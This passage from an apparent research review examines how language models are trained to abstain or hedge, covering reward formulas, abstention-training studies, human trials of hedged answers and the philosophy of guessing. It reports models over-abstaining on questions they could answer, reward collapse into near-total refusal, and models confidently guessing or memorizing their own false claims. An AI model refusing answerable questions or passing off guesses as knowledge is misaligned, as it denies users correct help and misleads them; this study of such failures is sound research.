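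Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and that none of the chatbots repeated the central false claims on the most sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A test that grades only short, exact facts would miss this kind of overconfidence, because the same answer can be true for some readers and false for others.

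## Can models be made to abstain without losing correct answers?

A model can abstain without losing correct answers only if every answer withheld would have been wrong. No method achieves this, so methods should be compared by how many correct answers they give up for each error they avoid. Developers can use selective prediction, which leaves the model unchanged and withholds its doubtful answers, or abstention training, which teaches the model to say "I don't know".

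### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective prediction, the model answers every question and a confidence estimator scores each answer. The user sees an answer only if its score passes a cut-off. These are common ways to calculate the score:

| Score | How it works | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Almost none |
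| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short extra query |
| Semantic entropy | Samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are | Several extra answers |
| Probe | Runs a small classifier on the network's internal values | A set of answers marked right or wrong, to train the classifier |

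For example, if eight of ten sampled answers name Portugal and two name Brazil, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten name Portugal, it is zero.

Raising the cut-off removes errors, but at an increasing price. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used a probe to filter the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. Their error rates imply these results per hundred questions:

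| Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 81% | 64.3 | 14.8 |
| 77% | 83% | 63.6 | 13.1 |
| 60% | 91% | 54.8 | 5.4 |
| 46% | 95% | 43.7 | 2.3 |

Cutting coverage from 79% to 77% removes 1.7 errors and 0.7 right answers per 100 questions. Cutting it from 60% to 46% removes 3 errors and 11 right answers, or nearly four right answers for each error. The second cut is worthwhile if an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only three times as much.

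A developer can move the cut-off without retraining the model. But the filter depends on the quality of its scores, and scores based on agreement between samples can't identify an educated guess that the model makes every time.

### Teaching with "I don't know" labels

*R-Tuning* by Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) was an early method of abstention training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as finding the questions that a model gets wrong, then training it to answer those questions with "I don't know". Zhang, Diao and Lin reported that the model became better at answering questions within its knowledge and abstaining on the rest, and that its ability to refuse carried over to other tasks.

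R-Tuning did much worse in a later test by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), who used it as a baseline for their own method in *TruthRL*. They put each training question to the model 256 times and labelled it "I don't know" only if every attempt failed. They then tested the trained model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems quite unlike its training questions. It abstained on 91.3% of them, including most of those it had solved before training, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

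Most of those abstentions must have been false. In the experiment with invented surnames, similar training also made models abstain on facts they had learned, especially when surnames were good predictors.

Like fixed examples of hedged answers, the labels also go out of date as training changes what the model knows.

### Paying for abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because it scores the model's current replies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns r, and an error earns −1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

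p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Answering pays when this is more than r, which means

p > (1 + r)/2

The abstention threshold is 50% when r is 0, 75% when r is 0.5, and 25% when r is −0.5. A test that deducts 3 points for an error and gives nothing for abstaining also has a threshold of 75%.

TruthRL, the method that Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed, sets r to 0. It uses a training algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question and calculates

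advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. If a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so training strengthens the abstentions. If it has five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.5, so training weakens them. Under a simpler scheme in which abstentions and errors both earn −1, training would favor neither in a group with no right answers.

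The researchers trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages, as percentages of all questions, when the models had no documents to consult:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B right | Llama 3.1 8B wrong | Qwen2.5 7B right | Qwen2.5 7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
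| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

Per hundred questions, TruthRL removed about 33 of Llama's errors and lost only one correct answer. For Qwen, it removed about 49 errors and lost four correct answers. In both cases, TruthRL lost far fewer correct answers per error removed than R-Tuning did.

TruthRL's loss of correct answers looks larger when its models are compared with models trained, with the same effort, simply to get more answers right. That version of Llama got 5.7 more questions right per hundred than TruthRL's version did, and for Qwen the difference was 10. TruthRL's models also remained unreliable, since about 40% of the answers they gave were wrong.

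Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried r at −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that 0 was best. But they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what r = 0 rewards. If each error loses 3 points, the version trained with r at 0.5 is the best of the three. On CRAG, with documents to consult, it would score about 3 points per hundred questions, compared with −2 for the version trained with r at 0.

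### Rewards that suit one model and not another

The same reward can have very different effects on two models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on questions from medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". Before training, and without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%. After training with different values of r, the results were:

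| r | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The thresholds explain much of this. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so when r is −0.5, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, and neither model abstained. At r = 0, Granite's overall accuracy of 47% is just below the threshold, so it would score higher by always abstaining than by always answering. It abstained on 78% of the questions. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions,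 so the percentages are imprecise.

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same two extremes on maths problems. Qwen3-8B, which got about three-quarters of them right, hardly ever abstained, whatever the fixed reward for abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B got 19% right, and its abstention rate climbed to about 100% during training when an abstention earned at least half as much as a right answer.

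A reward for abstaining can also fail because the model almost never abstains during training, and so never earns it. On open-ended maths problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen. After training, it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before the reinforcement learning, training Granite on examples in which the answer to a random 30% of questions was "I don't know". This version abstained on 39% of the problems, but got only 35% right and 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the first version, but also 31 fewer right ones.

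### When abstention takes over

A model that knows which questions it can answer should keep answering them, even if it does badly on the rest. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can make it abstain on them too.

The reward's effect on whether the model answers is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.001 when P is 0.1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which ought to stop P from falling so far. But the penalty's effect is also proportional to P(1 − P), so it almost disappears when P is very low.

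The model also uses some of the same weights for different questions, so errors on hard questions make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it has almost stopped answering, it gets very few chances to learn that answering the easy ones would increase its reward. A developer might not notice, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions on which always answering would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

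In a single run, a 7B model also stopped answering within ten steps and began again about 6,000 steps later. The researchers had chosen the mixture to produce a collapse, and they made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. The results therefore show that training can fail this way, but they don't show that it usually does. TruthRL didn't collapse, perhaps because its training questions were easier for the models.

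A different fault can make the reward for abstaining almost irrelevant. Suppose a GRPO group has four errors, which earn −1 each, and four abstentions, which earn r each. The average is (r − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is (r + 1)/2, so the advantage of an abstention is

(r − (r − 1)/2) ÷ ((r + 1)/2) = 1

The value of r has cancelled out, as it does in any group with only two kinds of reply. So r matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Che and colleagues found a similar problem with penalties. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, a penalty of 9 points has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, although with a penalty of 9 it should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

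This may be why TruthRL is so hard to adjust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained three models with r at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and tested each on three sets of questions. The threshold should have moved from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered more questions when abstaining earned more. Rewards can have a larger effect, as Granite's swing from 0% to 100% abstention shows, but that isn't useful control either.

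### Adjusting the reward to the question

Some newer methods vary the credit for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. Zeng and colleagues calculate the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting abstentions, then give each abstention a share of the right answers' advantage. The share is large when the group has many errors and can become negative when the group has many abstentions and right answers. On the maths problems, selective accuracy rose from 75% to 80% for Qwen3-8B and from 19% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model began abstaining on every question.

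Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from TruthRL's rewards and add a correction to the advantage of each abstention:

correction = 1 − 2 × (right answers ÷ all attempted answers in the group)

Abstentions gain 0.5 if a quarter of the attempts are right and lose 0.5 if three-quarters are. This correction strengthens the existing incentive but doesn't move the threshold, because TruthRL already favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

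The researchers tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets of questions, some of which a model should decline to answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR abstained more accurately than TruthRL on 17 of the collection's 31 parts. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do better on at least 17 parts by luck more than a third of the time. They also trained each model only once, so there is little evidence that TIAR is an improvement.

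### What ordinary training does to caution

Training that rewards only right answers tends to stop a model from abstaining. The two models in the TruthRL study abstained on about 15% of questions before any extra training, and on less than 1% after training with this reward.

Training in step-by-step reasoning can also make models less likely to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that it could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When unanswerable maths problems made up 10% of the training data, models largely recovered the ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. AbstentionBench, also from 2025, is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions".

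Two DeepSeek models fit this pattern. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 declined to answer 58% of the unanswerable questions in one test and 31% in another. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model with heavy training in reasoning, declined 52% and 9% in the same tests, respectively.

Liang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain when a question can't be answered and to name what is missing. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. On a question like this, the model earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for abstaining.

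After training that included unanswerable questions, the model's abstention rate on such questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. When the researchers left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy rose to 67.5%. The model trained without them abstained on 0.5% of answerable questions, while the model trained with them abstained on 20.4%, so learning to abstain lost about ten correct answers per hundred answerable questions.

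Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 36.2% of them and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. But the penalty scores a wrong answer above an abstention whenever an answer exists. This would encourage the model to guess a stranger's birthday, because that question has an answer.

### Guesses that become memories

Training can also make a model memorize its own false guesses. When a model reasons before answering, it may write several false claims and still reach a right answer. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces everything the model wrote, including the false claims.

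Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether six open models learn false claims from their own reasoning during post-training. They collected false claims from reasoning that had led to right answers and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. They then gave the question to versions of the model saved before and after the training step in which the claim appeared. On average, the models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often after that step. For false claims about questions that weren't in the training data, the increase was 0.17 points.

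Models remembered claims they later retracted about as well as claims they let stand. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives a right answer a larger advantage when few others in the group are right. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect only slightly.

Models also abstained less. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "None of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often once their training included the false claim.

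Multiple-choice questions don't show how often a model would state the false claim unprompted, although the claim also became more likely as a free-form answer. If the effect carries over, guessing becomes harder to distinguish from recall, because a claim that began as a guess would now be something the model had learned in training.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Rewarding only right answers makes models less cautious, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that it works well as a starting point for a system that should abstain, if a separate filter decides which answers to show.

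They began by asking why TruthRL beats a filter on the original model. At a fixed coverage c, a method can lower the error rate among its answers by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. They write this as

error rate = w/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here w is the share of all questions that the original model got wrong. A is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

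Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the new system answers 70. If 80% of the 30 withheld answers were wrong, withholding them removes 24 errors. If training also corrects 5 more answers than it makes wrong, 11 errors remain among the 70 answers, an error rate of 16%.

Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld were originally wrong, so about one in six of its abstentions lost a correct answer. The share of withheld answers that were wrong was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one based on token probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than the semantic-entropy filter at choosing when to abstain, and its advantage came from giving better answers.

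The researchers therefore trained models with a reward for right answers only and then filtered the results with a probe. They compared this with three kinds of abstention training, each time setting the cut-off so that both systems answered the same share of questions. These are the average error rates among the answers given:

| Abstention training | Its own error rate | Probe on the original model | Accuracy training plus probe |
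|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (r = 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did much better. Across TruthRL's three values of r, accuracy training plus a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and led by 1.5 points on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models, so neither method was clearly better.

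The filter is much easier to adjust, though. The developer can choose any coverage after training, while TruthRL produces a model with one answer rate. Adding a filter to that model can make it answer less often, but can't recover answers the model has learned not to give.

Accuracy training damaged some of the confidence scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A new probe trained on the updated model's internal values held up better. Nobody has tested whether such a probe can detect the false claims a model memorizes from its own reasoning.

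### Learning which answers to show

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the same two approaches on Qwen3-14B in the same month. They tried four versions of reinforcement learning. In three, the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt. In the fourth, a control, the stated threshold still varied but the reward always used 75%. For selective prediction, they trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They compared this selector with an ordinary P(True) score, adjusted so that its probabilities matched the model's accuracy. They tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

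Averaged over both thresholds, the results per hundred TriviaQA questions were:

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) filter | 20.2 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, version with closest coverage to the selector | 31.0 | 23.0 | 8.0 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector showed 11 more right answers than the P(True) filter without showing more wrong ones. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the P(True) filter showed only two answers out of 2,000. At the 65% threshold, the two methods showed answers about equally often, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the P(True) filter.

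The comparison with reinforcement learning is less even because the selector was trained on 2,000 questions, while reinforcement learning used only 504, although each selector took about a third as long to train. Results also varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't say which version of reinforcement learning was best.

Judging by these two studies, selective prediction is the better default for short factual questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Abstention training has not yet been shown to pick out wrong answers better than a good filter, and it is harder to control. It could still be useful where a filter is impractical, since filters need extra computation and those that use a probe also need access to the model's internal values. Neither study tested the largest commercial models or long replies.

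A better filter also recovers correct answers that a worse one would have withheld, but only on questions like the ones it learned from. Terven and colleagues tested their selector, without readjusting it, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. At the 65% threshold, at most 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At the 85% threshold, the limit was 15% and the actual figure was 34%. Part of the gap arose because the automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong. Even after the researchers corrected the cases they had checked by hand, the selector did no better on these questions than a system that always abstained.

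## What people take from a hedged answer

A hedge shows readers a doubtful answer that a filter would withhold, so it helps only if they understand how strong the warning is and can act on it. In experiments, most people notice hedges and become more doubtful, but they don't always make better decisions as a result.

### How people read probability words

On average, people rank probability words sensibly. A 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues covers 35 expressions whose average values rise fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses this meta-analysis to choose its hedges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several older studies and puts "almost certain" at 92%, "very likely" at 85%, "somewhat likely" at 59% and "not likely" at 21%. Small changes in wording can shift the average, though,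 from 40% for "not certain" to 56% for "I'm not certain, but it could be".

Individual readers vary widely around these averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), "possible" can mean any probability from 17% to 89%. Readers also take a word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "Probably born in Lisbon" may therefore sound more certain than "probably born in" some village, even when the model is equally confident in both.

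Language models generally assign higher probabilities to probability expressions than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found this by comparing 19 models' interpretations of 11 expressions with norms from 20 human studies. If models also use the expressions this way when they write, readers will assign a hedged claim a lower probability than the model does. The difference also affects the faithfulness scores described earlier, which rely on a language model to estimate how firm a reader would find each claim.

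People's willingness to use an answer can change sharply with its opening words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the reliance score was 88% for "I'm sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". There is no obvious reason why "I'm pretty confident it's" scored 84%, so much higher than "I'm pretty sure it's". Some of the difference may be chance, since the scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests as few as 25 responses per phrase.

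Abstention avoids this ambiguity as well as a percentage does, because "I don't know" has no strength for readers to misjudge.

### What readers can tell without a hedge

When a model simply explains its answer, people can barely tell whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer, to a multiple-choice exam question or a trivia question, was right.

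In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

The other 179 participants saw responses that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants were more confident when the response expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Explaining a guess at length may therefore partly offset the effect of hedging it.

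The researchers had varied the hedges without regard to the model's confidence. To see the effect of well-matched hedges, they looked at the cases where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on the exam questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

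Most participants didn't know the subjects, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A hedge can give readers reason to doubt an answer, but to find a better one they need some knowledge of the subject or a way to check. If the model had abstained, these participants would have had even less information.

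### "I'm not sure, but..."

People can do better with hedges when they are able to look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Half of its answers were wrong. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge.

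| What participants saw | Participants | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but..." | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 114 | – | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

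The hedges helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the system was wrong, they answered correctly 52% of the time if it had hedged and 44% if it hadn't. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%, presumably because a search usually confirmed the answer.

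Hedging didn't undo the harm from the wrong answers, though. On the questions the system got wrong, people who never saw its answers were right 65% of the time. If the system had abstained, more readers would probably have looked for themselves, since 93% of the group without AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of the group that saw unhedged answers. This favours abstention when half of a system's answers are wrong and checking is easy, but the case would be weaker for a more accurate system.

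Microsoft now gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

A later experiment gives some support to that warning. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 participants similar medical questions, again with an AI that was wrong half the time, but replaced the random hedges with a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. One group of 48 saw a single percentage for the whole answer, another saw one for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw doubtful words highlighted in red. The fourth saw no uncertainty information.

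None of the displays made participants more accurate. They answered 62% to 65% of the questions correctly with the displays and 66% without them. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With percentages for each step, people clicked a link on 32% of the questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%.

The model's estimates were often overconfident, which may explain why they didn't help. The step-by-step display may also have made people feel they had already checked the answer. If so, explaining a model's uncertainty in detail could work against the main benefit Kim and colleagues found.

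### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Hedging can stop a reader from accepting a wrong answer, but it can also make them reject a right one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both effects with a puzzle. In recorded games, a person who could see the target pattern told an AI which piece to place, and the AI chose from 24 similar-looking pieces. The 210 participants, most of whom couldn't see the board, took the person's role and decided whether to accept each move or intervene.

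The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of its messages:

| What participants saw | Participants | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 41 | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece | 42 | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 42 | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 42 | 60% | 50% |
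| The original message and the board | 43 | 65% | 30% |

In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for the same moves with the description alone. With these hedges, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

A real system doesn't have the correct answers to help it decide when to hedge. The fourth version hedged when the model's own estimates were most uncertain, and 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. People accepted 41% of those wrong moves, down from 57%, a difference that could be chance. They accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, down from 87%.

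The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty marked 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. At these rates, someone who saw all 42 would accept about 4.6 fewer wrong moves (29 × 0.16) and 4.9 fewer right ones (13 × 0.38), so the hedges would prevent about as many good decisions as bad ones. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62% instead of 56%), perhaps because the missing warning reassured them.

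The hedges had a precision of 69%, but hedges placed at random would have reached about 64%, because 64% of all the moves were wrong. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, which is no better than chance.

How precise a hedge has to be depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses L points, and rejecting an answer earns nothing. Let h be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. If hedges lower acceptance of wrong answers by a and of right answers by b, they help when

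h × a × L > (1 − h) × b

With the drops from the puzzle (a = 0.16 and b = 0.38), h must be above about 70% for a hedge to help when L is 1, but only above about 44% when L is 3. If a hedge lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would help whenever the hedged answers had less than an L/(1 + L) chance of being right. This is the same as the abstention threshold, because a hedge that makes someone reject an answer has the same effect as withholding it.

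These figures are rough. The fall from 87% to 49% rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers report it without a significance test. The formula also assumes that a rejected answer is lost. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could look the answer up, so even random hedges did little harm to right answers. The precision of a hedge therefore matters most when readers can't check the answer.

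Precise hedges may be harder to achieve in ordinary use than in the puzzle, because most answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time and hedges at random, nine out of ten hedges will be on correct answers.

### Learning to discount a confidence score

People can learn to correct for a model's overconfidence if they find out often enough whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants an AI's answers to a visual task, each with a confidence score. The participants judged whether each answer was right and immediately found out whether it was. The pictures didn't help them judge, so they had to rely on the scores.

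Participants trusted the AI too much at first. The researchers estimate that they took a confidence score of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. But in the group with an overconfident AI, correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, they rose from 62% to 88%. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

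This is encouraging for stated percentages, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger's birthplace may never find out whether the answer was right. And if a model's "probably" means different things in different subjects, as Liu and Cohan found, experience with one subject may mislead people in another.

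### How people respond to "I don't know"

People generally dislike abstentions, even when the alternative is a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American participants a system's responses to 18 general questions. The system abstained on none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of its remaining answers were false. Some of the groups with abstentions also saw a short reason, such as "I found conflicting information".

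Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with abstentions. They could partly tell the difference in accuracy, rating true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale. So mistaking false answers for true ones doesn't fully explain why they preferred false answers to abstentions.

When there were only two abstentions, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

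But the abstentions didn't significantly lower people's overall opinion of the system, a score that included whether they intended to use it again. This is some evidence against Wei Xing's prediction that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. The exception was participants who strongly disliked uncertainty. They rated the system that never abstained about 0.4 points higher, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Sessions lasted only about 17 minutes, so the results can't show who would still be using either system after a month.

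Abstentions also didn't make the remaining answers seem more accurate. Kalai and colleagues' threshold is meant to make unhedged answers trustworthy, but readers would benefit fully only if they noticed that. In this experiment, though, participants had no reason to trust the remaining answers more, because half of them were false in every group. A useful next experiment would test whether people notice when abstention does make a system's answers more reliable.

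These preferences can also affect training, because developers often use people's ratings to decide which replies to reinforce. Nahar and colleagues warn that if raters prefer a wrong answer to an abstention, training on their ratings will encourage guessing. Poelitz and colleagues cite *Relying on the Unreliable* for the argument that training on human feedback penalizes expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since first-person hedges improved people's answers but lowered their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

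This evidence is indirect. Satisfaction scores from ordinary participants may differ from the choices of trained raters who compare two replies and have time to check them. None of these experiments compares a hedged guess with an abstention on the same question, although developers have to choose between the two.

### Guesses that give their basis

Even less evidence exists on guesses that state their basis, such as "probably Portugal, judging by her surname". The closest comes from the puzzle, where a precise description of the chosen piece, without any hedge, led people to accept fewer wrong moves but no fewer right ones. The AI seemed just as confident as before, but people could compare its choice with what they had asked for. A stated basis could similarly help a genealogist who knows that the woman took her husband's surname.

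However, describing a piece tells readers what the AI did, while stating a basis tells them why it gave an answer, and reasons can persuade people as well as inform them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence without helping people spot errors, and Villavicencio and colleagues found that a breakdown of the reasoning reduced checking. "Judging by her surname" is short, but some readers might still take it as another reason to believe the guess.

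An experiment could settle this by giving people the same guess in four forms: without qualification, with "probably", with a percentage, and with its basis. Some participants would also learn a fact that undermines the basis, for example, that the woman's family emigrated two generations earlier. If disclosing the basis works as intended, those participants should become much less willing to accept the guess, while the others should trust it about as much as its accuracy justifies.

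## When an educated guess is honest and when it misleads

A guess that is likely to be right can still mislead a reader who takes it for something the model knows. Philosophers have studied the difference between asserting and guessing in people, and developers have written rules about it for their models.

### Asserting and guessing

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. His view explains why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, and why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true. It also explains why a lottery ticket holder who is told "Your ticket lost" by someone who hasn't heard the result can object that the speaker didn't know that, even though in a million-ticket draw the speaker is almost certainly right.

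A surname, like a lottery ticket, gives only odds. Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule lets a model state flatly that a woman is Portuguese if the chance is 80% and the threshold is 75%. Williamson's rule forbids this even at 99% if the surname is the model's only evidence. The model could still say "probably Portuguese", since that may well count as knowledge. His rule therefore depends on where an answer came from, which is hard for models to identify.

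Guessing has looser rules, but Horowitz (2026) argues in *Guesswork* that it does have some. People criticize a student who picks the answer her evidence supports least, and the saying "your guess is as good as mine" would be pointless if all guesses were equally good. Some philosophers have thought guessing has no rules, and L. Jonathan Cohen called it "a substitute for proper reasoning".

Horowitz defines a guess as an answer to a forced choice, and allows a person to guess an option if their credence, or degree of confidence, in it is at least as high as in the other. Asked to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars will all be green Toyotas", a sensible person picks the Toyotas, although both claims are almost certainly false. New information can reverse a guess. If somebody's pet is either a cat or a lizard, "cat" is the better guess because cats are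 more popular, but learning that the pet is green makes "lizard" the only sensible guess.

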